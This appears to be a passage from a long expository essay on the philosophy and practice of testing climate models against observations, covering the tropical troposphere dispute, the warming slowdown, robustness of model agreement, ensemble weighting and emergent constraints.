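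Scientists have no thermometer readings from the ice age, so they infer its temperatures from proxies such as the chemistry of old ice and fossil shells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways in which proxies can mislead. A proxy may respond to more than temperature, as tree rings do to rainfall and soil. Scientists calibrate many proxies against modern measurements, but the relationship may have been different thousands of years ago. Some proxies record single years, while others combine a century or more. Despite these problems, proxies can reveal an error of 5 °C, like CESM2's, but probably not an error of half a degree.

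A cold climate may also be a poor guide to a warm one. The clouds and ice that amplify cooling differ from those that will amplify warming, and sensitivity can itself change as the planet warms. Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues, in *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, describe the Hamburg model's response to rising carbon dioxide as highly nonlinear, so a second doubling need not add the same warming as the first. Warm periods such as the Pliocene are closer to the climate people want to predict, but scientists know less about the carbon dioxide, ice and coastlines of three million years ago than about those of the last ice age.

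### What has to be added to a good fit

In 2017, Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn asked what would justify trusting the projections of a model that fits the past. Fit alone is not enough, for the reasons Kiehl's models illustrate. The three researchers also considered whether established physics and other background knowledge support the model's components, and whether other models give the same result. None of these considerations is conclusive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baumberger and his colleagues argue that examining them together can make up for some of the weaknesses of each.

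The tuning of the Hamburg model illustrates what support for the components would involve. The team had an independent reason to increase the mixing around shallow clouds, because several studies had just linked that process to climate sensitivity. The change also did not harm the rest of the model. Two other adjustments, to the humidity at which clouds form and to the ice inside them, were compromises between lowering the model's sensitivity and keeping its other features realistic.

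The team did not constrain individual cloud feedbacks while tuning the model, and Mauritsen and Roeckner warn that these feedbacks may differ from independent estimates. If they do, the model reproduces past warming only because its errors cancel, and those errors may stop cancelling as the planet warms. Agreement with the estimates would be a reason to expect the model to keep working in a warmer climate.

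## Cases where models and observations disagreed

Climate models have disagreed with measurements many times. In four well-known disputes, scientists responded by revising measurements, forcings or the weight they gave to particular models. If nothing could count against a model, they would have explained away each disagreement and changed nothing. These revisions aren't enough to answer the charge of unfalsifiability, since anyone can remove a mismatch by adjusting something. A good repair to a model or dataset also has consequences that can be checked with other evidence, as when the astronomers who attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet worked out where to look for it.

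### Warming high above the tropics

In climate models, the air several kilometres above the tropics warms faster than the surface. As moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat. A warmer surface puts more water vapour into the air, so more heat is released higher up. Mitchell (2020) traces this result to simulations from the 1970s and calls it robust. Any warming of the tropical surface should produce the same pattern, whether the cause is carbon dioxide, a brighter sun or El Niño.

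In 1990, Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published the first analysis of air temperatures from satellites, and found no warming between 1979 and 1988. The satellites measure microwaves emitted by oxygen molecules, and these emissions grow stronger as the air warms. To get a long record, researchers have to combine readings from many satellites and correct for drifting orbits and instruments. Weather balloons carry thermometers, but manufacturers changed the instruments and their sun shielding over the years. A US government report in 2006 concluded that satellites, balloons and models agreed for the globe as a whole, but found a "potentially serious inconsistency" in the tropics.

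The next year, David Douglass, Christy, Benjamin Pearson and S. Fred Singer compared 67 model runs with the tropical records and reported a statistically significant disagreement. Singer wrote that the result "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming". That doesn't follow, because surface warming from any cause should have produced the missing warming aloft. But a real mismatch would mean that the models or the measurements were wrong in some important way.

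Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, replied that the statistical test was faulty. They reran it with 19 models, whose average trend for the lower few kilometres of tropical air was 0.215 °C a decade between 1979 and 1999. The models' trends had a standard deviation of 0.092. Douglass and his co-authors had divided the gap between models and observations by the standard error of the average:

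0.092 / √19 = 0.021 °C a decade

This figure measures how precisely the models' average is known, and it shrinks as more models are added. A doctor who has measured 10,000 men knows their average height to within a millimetre, but a patient 5 cm shorter than average may still belong to the same population. The real climate is like that one patient. Five runs of one Japanese model, with identical physics and forcings, gave trends from 0.04 to 0.37 °C a decade, depending on when El Niños occurred.

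Santer and his co-authors therefore added the uncertainty of the observed trend. The record had 252 monthly readings, but because warm months tend to follow warm months, it held only about as much information as 16 independent readings. For the Alabama record (UAH), the margin became √(0.021² + 0.138²), or 0.14. The other record in the table comes from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a California company that starts from the same raw satellite data.

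| Satellite record | Observed trend, °C a decade | Gap from the models' average | Gap in the 2007 test's margins | Gap in the corrected margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.166 | 0.049 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| UAH | 0.060 | 0.155 | 7.16 | 1.11 |

A gap of more than about two margins counts as significant, so both records differ significantly from the models in the 2007 test and neither does in the corrected one. Santer and colleagues also ran the 2007 test on artificial data that contained no real difference, and it produced significant differences far more often than should happen by chance.

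The corrected test is very lenient, however. With a margin of 0.14, the average of the models would have failed only if the tropical air had cooled by about 0.1 °C a decade or more. Anyone sympathetic to Pielke's question would find such a test unimpressive.

Santer and his co-authors also ran a stricter test, on the difference between surface and upper-air temperatures. El Niño warms both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its influence. Whether the models passed depended on which satellite record was more accurate. They passed with the RSS record, but with the UAH record their average failed with all four surface records, and between 31% and 88% of the individual runs failed too.

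Critics also complained that the 2008 comparison stopped in 1999, when most of the simulations ended, although satellite data continued. In 2010, Ross McKitrick, Stephen McIntyre and Chad Herman extended it to 2009 and found that the models' tropical trends were two to four times the observed ones, a significant difference. Christy and his co-authors (2010) calculated the ratio of warming in the lower air to warming at the surface, which depends less on the timing of El Niños. They estimated it at about 0.8 in the observations and 1.4 in the models.

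### Corrections to the satellites and balloons

Researchers at RSS had already found a mistake in the UAH record in 2005. Satellites drift, so they pass over a place at a slightly different time of day each year, and Spencer and Christy had corrected for this wrongly. The mistake could be seen without a climate model, and Spencer and Christy accepted the finding. RealClimate reported that fixing it raised their global trend from 0.086 to 0.12 °C a decade, while the RSS trend was 0.19.

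The balloon records changed as well. A team at the University of Vienna had produced three versions of its record by 2007. The oldest showed little warming of the tropical air, and the newer two showed much more. According to Santer and colleagues, Douglass's group had access to all three and used only the oldest.

Wind measurements provided a more independent check. Differences in temperature between places make the wind change with height, so scientists can estimate temperature trends from the winds that balloons record, without relying on the balloons' thermometers. Steven Sherwood and colleagues used the winds to check their corrected balloon record. According to RealClimate, they deliberately left out satellite data so that scientists could still test the balloon and satellite records against each other. The Sherwood record also showed more warming of the lower tropical air than the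 records Douglass had used.

### Whether models may correct data

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd used this dispute to argue that measurements depend on theory. In *The role of 'complex' empiricism in the debates about satellite data*, Lloyd (2012) distinguished "direct" from "complex" empiricists. Direct empiricists assume that a dataset shows the world as it is, so a model that disagrees with it must be wrong. Complex empiricists hold that researchers build a dataset from raw readings using assumptions that may be wrong, and that a well-supported theory can be a reason to look for the error in the data.

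Lloyd considered Christy and Spencer direct empiricists. They said that balloons independently confirmed their satellite record, and Christy spoke of balloons as showing how the real world operates. But they had also used balloon data to choose how to combine the data from different satellites, so the confirmation was not fully independent. The 2007 paper that Christy wrote with Douglass, Pearson and Singer plotted observed trends as single points without margins of error. Lloyd thought it unreasonable to discard models with many other successes because of one disagreement with such uncertain data.

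She is right about the data, but her view can protect a theory from refutation. If scientists trust a satellite record because it agrees with the models, then count that agreement as support for the models, no measurement could count against the models. The 2008 paper comes close to this in one place, where it treats the RSS record's fit with the theory of rising moist air as a reason to favour that record. The argument also rests on observations. In both satellite records, the air aloft warms more than the surface from month to month and year to year. Over decades, this pattern continues in the RSS record but not in the UAH record. Nobody had proposed a mechanism that would produce the extra warming over a year but not over a decade, though a critic of the models would be looking for one.

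Scientists can avoid this problem by correcting data for reasons that would hold even if the models were wrong. The drift correction and the wind measurements meet that condition, but preferring the warmer record because it is warmer would not. Lloyd pointed to other evidence, such as sea temperatures, water vapour in the air and the retreat of tropical glaciers.

### The part of the mismatch that survived

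Better data and longer records narrowed the gap but did not close it, which suggests that faulty data was not the whole explanation. In *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers*, McKitrick and Christy compared 38 models of the generation from around 2020 with satellites, balloons and weather reanalyses for 1979–2014. All 38 warmed too much in the layers they examined, and the excess now appeared over the whole globe as well as the tropics. The same year, Mitchell, Seviour, Haimberger, Polvani and others (2020) also found considerable excess warming in the tropics. McKitrick (2020) wrote that neither team had known of the other's work, and that the problem had got worse over time. Leopold Haimberger, who made the Vienna balloon records, had co-written the 2008 reply, so the finding did not come only from sceptics.

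Some published comparisons exaggerate the gap. RealClimate warned against comparing one of the satellite products with the model's temperature at a single height, because the satellite reading covers a deep layer of air that extends into the stratosphere, which has cooled. But the IPCC accepted in 2021, with medium confidence, that models overestimate warming in the upper tropical atmosphere by at least 0.1 °C a decade.

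Mitchell's team linked the excess warming to the sea surface, which had warmed too much in the models. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2021. Of their model runs up to 2018, 13% had tropical warming trends within the observed range, and those runs also had little warming in the central and eastern Pacific. Some of these runs came from models with high climate sensitivity, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that sensitivity is low. It does shift attention to the Pacific, which the models also have trouble simulating.

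The physics of rising moist air has come out of this dispute fairly well, and the simulated amount of warming has not.

### The slowdown after 1998

The condition Pielke quoted in 2009 was that simulations ruled out a flat trend of 15 years or more. It came from *State of the Climate in 2008*, an annual report by the American Meteorological Society. Jeff Knight and colleagues at the British Met Office wrote the passage, in a section on whether the last decade's temperatures falsified climate predictions. After removing El Niño's influence, they had found no warming between 1999 and 2008.

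By 2013 some critics said the limit had been reached. It had not clearly been reached, but the trend for 1998–2012 came close enough that scientists looked hard for causes.

Gaps and biases in the temperature records were part of the cause. Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way found in 2014 that the main British record left out much of the fast-warming Arctic, and that filling the gaps made the trend since 1997 about two and a half times as large. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) corrected for a shift from ships to buoys in measuring sea temperature. Buoys give readings about 0.12 °C cooler than ships do, so their growing share of the data had made the ocean seem to warm more slowly. The correction raised the 1998–2012 trend from 0.039 to 0.086 °C a decade.

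Critics accused NOAA of adjusting its data to remove the slowdown, and the chairman of the House science committee demanded the scientists' emails. In 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested the correction by building separate records from buoys alone, diving floats alone and satellites alone, none of which could be affected by the change from ships to buoys. These records agreed with NOAA's corrected version and not with the old one. NOAA had not used the float or satellite data, so its correction amounted to a prediction of what they would show.

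The explanation from internal variability also had to yield a prediction that could fail. Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie showed in 2013 that a model reproduced the slowdown when they forced the sea surface in the eastern tropical Pacific, about 8% of the globe, to follow the measured temperatures. This was a hindcast, and much of the match came from the measurements they had put in. But if a cool Pacific had been holding global temperature down, warming should have caught up once the Pacific was no longer cool. The IPCC's 2013 forecast of larger 15-year trends could have failed in a similar way. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for global temperature.

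The IPCC and Kosaka and Xie were right that warming would resume, but they had not said in which year or how fast. The revisions to forcing are a less convincing explanation. Volcanic and solar changes did occur, but their effect was small, and scientists estimated it after they knew that models and observations disagreed.

### Models that were too sensitive

Models from around 2020 raised the opposite worry. Mark Zelinka and colleagues (2020) examined 27 of them and found climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation. They traced most of the increase to clouds outside the tropics. In many older models, these clouds held too much ice. As the planet warmed, the ice turned to droplets and the brighter clouds reflected more sunlight, which limited the warming. Some modellers had made the clouds more realistic, which weakened this effect. The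 change may have made the models less accurate overall, by exposing another error that the old clouds had offset.

Observations could settle part of the question, because the high-sensitivity models also simulated recent decades. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared models with the warming since 1981. Cooling from airborne particles changed little worldwide over much of that period, so errors in simulating it were less likely to hide errors in sensitivity. The high-sensitivity models tended to warm too fast. Simulations of the last ice age also counted against at least one of them.

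In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a probability above 66% that climate sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4 °C, using evidence that did not rely on the new models' own values. For global temperature, it no longer used the spread of the models as its range of projections, as earlier reports had largely done. It gave more weight to results that fitted past warming and the new estimate of sensitivity, so some models counted for more than others. Hausfather and several co-authors complained in 2022 that other researchers were still averaging all the models together and so projecting too much warming.

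Giving a model less weight because it warmed too fast in the past produces a new prediction only about the future, where the weighted range of warming is lower than the unweighted one. The IPCC's central estimate was that average warming would reach 1.5 °C above the late nineteenth century in the early 2030s. If temperatures over the next decade stay near the top of the IPCC's range, the panel will have down-weighted the wrong models.

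The screening also rules out sensitivities that are too low, such as 1.8 °C, which is below the IPCC's range. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce how the planet's energy balance has changed since 2001.

### The Pacific, the heat of 2023 and the energy imbalance

In most models, rising carbon dioxide warms the eastern tropical Pacific at least as much as the western. Since about 1980, the western side has warmed while much of the east has warmed little or even cooled. Robert Jnglin Wills and colleagues concluded in 2022 that internal variability alone was very unlikely to account for the difference between models and observations. The models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, perhaps because their eastern Pacific is too cold to begin with. They may also lack a forcing, such as meltwater from Antarctica.

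These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the cool east is a fluctuation, it should end, and global warming should speed up when it does. If it is a response to greenhouse gases, and the models get that response wrong, it should persist. Nobody has yet corrected the models in a way that settles the question. The Pacific pattern has lasted more than forty years, so it is hard to attribute to a passing fluctuation, and this weakens the simple account of the slowdown.

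Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens, climate scientists who use models in their own work, argued in *The other climate crisis* (2025), in *Nature*, that discrepancies between models and observations are accumulating. They credited the usual approach to modelling with successes, including predicting the faster warming of land and of the Arctic, but thought it was failing to anticipate many regional changes. Isla Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, who also work with climate models, reviewed how well models match past trends in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (2025) and set out procedures for comparing models with observations.

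Global temperature then rose sharply in 2023. Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Nature* in March 2024 that the year had been about 0.2 °C warmer than expected, and that no year had confounded climate scientists' forecasts more. An El Niño was developing, but the heat arrived early. Scientists have proposed several other contributors:

- an international rule that cut the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, leaving fewer particles to brighten the clouds
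- a rising phase of the solar cycle
- a decline in low cloud, which Helge Goessling and colleagues linked to a record low in the sunlight the planet reflected

Satellite images independently support part of the shipping explanation, because the bright tracks that ships leave in clouds became rarer after the rule took effect. Most estimates of the rule's effect on global temperature are well below 0.2 °C. The decline in cloud has been measured, but its cause is uncertain. It could be cleaner air, natural fluctuation or warming itself. If warming caused the decline, climate sensitivity may be higher than the IPCC estimates.

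Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues found that existing models produce jumps of this size in only 1.6% of years, but about 10% of the time when an El Niño follows a long spell of its cool counterpart, La Niña, as it did in 2023. If they are right, the models don't need fixing and temperatures should fall back towards the earlier trend. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that cuts in shipping pollution and a climate sensitivity of about 4.5 °C explained much more of the heat, and they expected temperatures to stay near or above 1.5 °C of warming. The year 2025 was a little cooler than 2024 but still among the three warmest on record. That does not decide between the two explanations, but a few more years of data should.

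The mismatch over the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it loses to space, has been harder to resolve. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the imbalance had more than doubled in about two decades, from roughly 0.6 to 1.3 watts per square metre. Models had produced a slower rise. Satellites measured the increase and ocean temperatures at depth support it, so faulty data are unlikely to explain the mismatch. Scientists have not agreed on whether the models misrepresent airborne particles, clouds or both.

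### The US Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, McKitrick and Spencer. The government was then moving to withdraw its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The five authors wrote that climate models generally "run hot", simulating too much surface warming in recent decades and too much amplification of that warming higher in the atmosphere. They added that models whose sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.7 °C offer little guidance.

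The complaint about the upper air is well supported, and the IPCC had already accepted it. The complaint about the range of sensitivities is weaker, because the IPCC no longer takes its estimate from that range. In a reply of over 400 pages, more than 85 scientists led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp said the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented the research. The US National Academies concluded in September that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

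The report reproduced a figure from the supplement to Hausfather's study of old projections, showing that early modellers had often assumed too much carbon dioxide. Hausfather complained to *Wired* that the report had ignored the study's main finding, that the models had done well. The figure concerned the carbon dioxide levels fed into the models, not the models' response to them.

The report that climate models predict too much warming and the charge that their projections are unfalsifiable cannot both be right. A model that predicts too much warming has made a prediction that temperature measurements can contradict, and Christy has spent more than thirty years making such measurements.

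## Agreement among models

Nobody can yet compare a projection for the 2090s with measurements, so scientists often cite agreement among models. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd 2014) reports that Zachary Pirtle and two colleagues looked through six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that treated such agreement as a reason for confidence. Philosophers call a result robust if it persists across models with different assumptions, but they disagree about whether robustness is evidence. Two dozen models might agree on more than 2 °C of warming because the world will warm that much, or because their makers all made the same mistake.

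### How scientists assemble an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of model runs whose results scientists compare or combine. The runs may come from one model started from different states, which shows internal variability, or from one model with different settings. A multi-model ensemble uses models from different centres, with different grids, cloud formulas and ways of solving the equations.

Any research centre that completes the comparison project's published standard experiments can submit its results to a multi-model ensemble, and nobody designs the ensemble to cover every plausible way of modelling the climate. The climate scientist Reto Knutti called this practice "model democracy". The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, attributes it to a lack of agreed criteria for deciding which model is best, which leaves scientists with no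 obvious grounds for excluding any. The IPCC partly departed from the practice in 2021, when it gave less weight to models whose simulated warming was too fast.

A 2005 experiment shows how much an ensemble's range depends on how scientists build it. David Stainforth and colleagues used volunteers' home computers to run thousands of simulations with versions of a single British model that differed in their uncertain settings. Climate sensitivity ranged from less than 2 °C to more than 11 °C across these versions, but only from 2.1 to 4.7 °C across the models that centres submitted around 2011.

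### What agreement by itself could show

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked what scientists may conclude when nearly all their models agree on a hypothesis, such as that the 2090s will be more than 2 °C warmer than the 1890s on a given forcing path. She considered three possible conclusions and found that climate scientists could not show that the conditions for drawing any of them were met.

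| Possible conclusion | What scientists would have to show |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably true | At least one model in the ensemble is probably right on this question, or past agreements of this kind usually proved correct |
| Scientists should be significantly more confident in it | The models would be much less likely to agree if the hypothesis were false |
| The evidence for it is more secure | The evidence would survive if an assumption behind one of the models failed |

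The argument that agreement makes a result probably true is that if one of the models is right and they all give the same answer, that answer is right. But the models may resemble one another closely and leave most of the alternatives untried, and nobody knows how far the plausible alternatives extend. All 38 models that McKitrick and Christy tested erred in the same direction, so an ensemble of that size can fail to include a correct model. A good track record would strengthen the argument, but scientists have had few chances to check models' agreed projections of long-term change, and most of those were for global temperature.

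The argument for more confidence depends on the models erring independently. Suppose they do, and each has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If five models all answer yes, the odds on yes rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6. With 20 models, the factor is over 3,000. But if the 20 models are copies of one another, they will always agree, and the factor is only 1.5, as it would be for a single model. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which Parker also considered, needs the same two assumptions, that each juror is right more often than not and that jurors judge independently. Nobody has established either assumption for climate models on questions about the distant future.

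Parker took the idea of security from the philosopher Kent Staley. A scientist who treats one model's result as evidence relies on its ocean formula being good enough. If a model with a different ocean formula gives the same result, her evidence can still hold even if the first formula is wrong. But the agreement doesn't protect her against a bad cloud formula that both models use.

Parker called her findings "disappointing". They mean that the number of agreeing models adds little support for a hypothesis unless scientists can say why the models would have disagreed if it were false. They don't imply that the projected warming is doubtful, since physics or observations may strongly support a hypothesis on which models agree.

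### Lloyd's argument from a shared cause

Elisabeth Lloyd reached a more favourable conclusion by asking what the models have in common. She built on the ecologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that biologists should compare several simplified models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, the shared assumption is probably the reason. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models alone cannot confirm a theory, because it involves no data. Levins replied that the data come in earlier, as support for both the shared assumption and the assumptions that vary.

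Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, applied the idea to 14 climate models, which had produced 58 simulations of the twentieth century. The models represented clouds and other processes differently, but all of them included greenhouse gases and warmed late in the century. In 2014 she added a contrast with 19 simulations from five models using natural forcings alone, which came out too cool.

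Her full argument has five steps:

1. The models share a causal core, in this case the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat.
2. Experiments support the core independently, beginning with John Tyndall's laboratory work in the mid-nineteenth century.
3. The models differ in their other assumptions, and each version has some evidence behind it, though not enough to show which is best.
4. Every model produces the same pattern of warming, and measurements confirm it.
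5. Scientists should therefore be more confident that the core caused the warming.

The third step makes this argument more than a count of the models that agree. If different observations support each model's cloud formula, each model is rather like a separate experiment on the greenhouse core, and a varied set of successful experiments supports a hypothesis better than repetitions of one. Lloyd also wanted successes that tuning could not explain. For example, models that included greenhouse gases matched the observed change in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and modellers had not used that measurement in developing them.

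Lloyd recognised that models may agree because modellers share habits and conventions. Jeffrey Kiehl's 2007 paper raises a more specific difficulty, which is that the models' forcing and sensitivity offset each other. Lloyd quotes the start of the paper, where Kiehl writes that people view the models' match with past warming as a "reassuring confirmation", and she notes in 2014 that he went on to criticise that inference. His result barely weakens the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming, because the runs without them were too cool. But models with very different sensitivities shared the same core and fitted the same record, so Lloyd's argument supports claims about the cause of the warming much better than claims about how much is still to come.

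### Whether Parker and Lloyd disagree

Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, argues that Parker and Lloyd were answering different questions. Parker asked whether agreement among models makes a particular prediction more likely to be true, while Lloyd asked whether a type of model, defined by its causal core, has enough support for scientists to keep working with it.

Gluck illustrates the difference with election forecasts. If several models all predict votes from economic growth and differ only in how heavily they weight it, their agreement on a winner means little. It means more if one model uses the economy, another the candidates' popularity and a third their policies. But to model future elections, a forecaster needs to know which of these causes moves voters, and a mix of incompatible explanations doesn't help with that, even if all the models happened to predict the right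 winner.

Gluck thinks Lloyd's question is more relevant to whether climate modelling deserves trust. He adds that because greenhouse models are a robust type, their agreement on more than 2 °C of warming by the 2090s should increase confidence in that figure. Parker's question applies to this inference. The models' shared core implies warming, but the amount depends on clouds and other feedbacks, and all the models could be wrong about those in the same direction.

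The philosopher Aki Lehtinen described in 2016 how robustness can increase support for a result without any new data. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure of the greenhouse core and 30% sure that a certain cloud formula is good enough, and treats the two as independent. A projection that needs both has support of 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. She then finds that ten other cloud formulas lead to the same projection, and she is 80% sure that at least one of the eleven is good enough. The support rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The evidence for the core now supports the projection more strongly because the projection no longer depends on one doubtful formula. Lehtinen warned that checking for robustness can also leave support unchanged or reduce it. Parker's objection applies to the 80%, since someone has to justify the belief that at least one of the eleven formulas is good enough.

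In the same year, Martin Vezér combined Lloyd's variety of evidence with Staley's idea of security. He argued that together they explain why the evidence that people are the main cause of recent warming is strong despite the models' imperfections. Most of that evidence would still hold if one model had an error.

Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. For instance, a second climate model would help by showing that the first model's warming did not come from a quirk of its cloud formula. Harris (2025) accepts in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account works for experiments but questions whether it extends to comparisons between models.

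Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks philosophers have been wrong to blame the models. He argues that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses exclude one another. If every model projects between 2.4 and 2.8 °C, every projection falls within both "2 to 3 °C" and "2.3 to 4 °C", so the agreement cannot show which range to accept. Agreement could help decide between "people caused most of the warming" and "people did not".

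### Shared code and shared errors

Models from different centres often share parts. A centre without the resources to write a whole model may use another centre's atmosphere or ocean code and add its own components. Modellers who share no code still read the same papers, use grids of similar size and tune their models to the same satellite measurements.

In 2011, David Masson and Reto Knutti drew a family tree of climate models by grouping those that simulated the most similar temperature and rainfall. Models from the same centre tended to be grouped together, as did models from different centres that used the same atmospheric model. In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues instead used the models' code history to trace the ancestry of 167 models. They found 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties.

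A short calculation shows what shared errors do to an average. Let each of *n* models have an error of typical size *σ*, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation *r*. Then:

variance of the average error = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* independent models, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

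With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 30/9.7, or about 3. If a single model is typically wrong by 0.5 °C, the average of these 30 is typically wrong by about 0.28 °C, compared with about 0.09 °C if the models were independent. Adding more models of the same kind barely reduces this error, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here.

Real correlations between models' errors vary with the pair of models and the quantity being simulated. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that an ensemble of 24 models was equivalent to 7.5 to 9 independent ones. They used the models' errors in simulating the present climate, but nobody can measure how strongly the models' errors about 2100 are correlated.

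### Why the spread is not a probability distribution

The share of models that project an outcome would be the probability of that outcome only if the models were something like a random sample of the ways the climate might behave. If 15 of 20 models project more than 3 °C of warming, and one centre then submits five variants of a model that projects less warming than that, the share falls from 75% to 60%, although nobody has learned anything about the climate. The spread of projections can be too narrow because the models share errors or lack the same process, and it can also be too wide because the ensemble includes models with known faults.

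Scientists and philosophers have disagreed about whether to turn ensemble results into probabilities. Parker (2010), in *Whose Probabilities?*, defends a middle position with three requirements, which she calls ownership, justification and robustness. Roughly, some scientist should be willing to hold the probabilities as her own, be able to defend them, and find that they change little under other reasonable methods. Simply counting models does not meet any of these requirements.

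Machine-learning climate models provide a current example of a misleading spread. They learn from data to reproduce past weather, and most do not solve physical equations. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five of these AI models with five physics-based ones for 1979–2014, giving all of them observed sea temperatures. Monthly temperatures over land varied less among the AI models, with a variance of 0.73 K² (a typical difference from the average of about 0.9 °C), than among the physics-based ones, with a variance of 2.18 K² (about 1.5 °C).

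The AI models probably agreed closely because they had all been trained on the same dataset, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. Landsberg and colleagues compared both ensembles with ERA5 and found that the AI ensemble's range of monthly temperatures was somewhat too narrow, while the physics-based ensemble's was too wide by a larger margin. Anyone who read these ranges as probabilities would have underestimated the risk of extreme months with the AI ensemble and overestimated it with the physics-based one.

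The researchers also examined runs in which the sea was 2 °C warmer everywhere. The variance between the AI models roughly doubled, to 1.42 K², and their responses became physically implausible. One of the five simulated cooling near the surface over much of the world's land. The models' agreement about the past was no indication that this would happen. The physics-based models have larger errors in their average climate, but their agreement does not come from training on a single record.

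### Weighting the models

If some models are near copies and others fit observations badly, an obvious remedy is to stop counting them equally. Knutti and several colleagues proposed a formula in 2017 that gives each model a weight of:

exp(−*D*²/*a*²) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(−*S*²/*b*²) over the other models)

*D* is the model's distance from observations, and *S* is its distance from each of the other models. The constants *a* and *b* set how much bad fits and near copies reduce a model's weight. Suppose three models fit equally well, two of them are identical and the third is very different. Each copy gets half the third model's weight, so after scaling the copies have 25% each and the third has 50%.

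Lukas Brunner and colleagues used this method on models from around 2020. In a scenario with very high emissions, it lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C and narrowed the likely range by 13%.

Weighting fails if it is based on qualities that have little to do with future warming. A model whose errors cancel out in the past gets a high weight but may still project the future badly. Andreas Weigel and colleagues showed in 2010 that badly chosen weights can harm projections more than good weights improve them, so equal weights may be safer when nobody knows which past errors matter. Penalizing models for similarity can also make projections worse. Two models may be similar because developers copied a mistake from one into the other, or because both represent the climate correctly, and their output alone doesn't show which.

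### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint is a relation, across an ensemble of models, between something scientists can observe now and a change they want to predict. Alex Hall and Xin Qu found a well-known example in 2006. Snow reflects sunlight, so when it melts the ground absorbs more heat. In models where the land darkened more per degree of warming between April and May, it also darkened more per degree of long-term warming. Scientists can measure the spring change every year and use it to identify the more realistic models.

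Suppose, for example, that each model's climate sensitivity in °C is close to 1 + 2*x*, where *x* is the model's value for some observable quantity. If scientists measure the real *x* as 0.9, give or take 0.1, the relation suggests a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, give or take 0.2, plus an allowance because the models don't fit the relation exactly. If the models' sensitivities range from 2 to 5 °C, the measurement appears to remove most of the uncertainty.

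But a researcher who searches through hundreds of quantities will find some that correlate with sensitivity by chance. Errors shared among the models make this more likely. With 24 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 or stronger between unrelated quantities arises by chance about 5% of the time. If the 24 models are equivalent to only 8 independent ones, it arises about a third of the time. A physical reason for the relation, like the melting snow, gives some protection against mistaking a chance correlation for a real one.

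In 2018, Peter Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 proposed constraints on climate sensitivity. The original explanation held up for four. They found reasons to doubt six others, and another six had no testable explanation. Two years later, Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 constraints from earlier studies on the newer generation of models and found that most of the relations were weaker than in the older ones.

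Each new generation of models can therefore refute a constraint found in the previous one, but it cannot reveal a process that every model lacks. If warming eventually changes clouds in a way that no model includes, the observed value of *x* will give a precise but wrong estimate of sensitivity, and no weighting of the models will correct it.

### Choosing a policy without choosing a model

Scientists often average an ensemble of models into a single projection. One reason is that the ensemble mean usually matches past climate better than the individual models do on average. Manski points out that this may follow from algebra alone. If two models project 2 and 4 °C and the true value is 6 °C, their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The squared error of their mean, 3 °C, is 9. The mean has the smaller squared error even though it is 3 °C too low. The same would hold for any true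 value, as long as the models differed, so the comparison is no evidence that averaging brings a projection close to the truth.

Manski prefers to keep every credible model and choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever one is right. In 2021 he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied a rule called minimax regret to climate policy. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the best policy would have, and the rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this invented example, the costs include the expense of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

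| Policy | Cost if the cool model is right | Cost if the hot model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Middle course | 4 | 8 | 1 |
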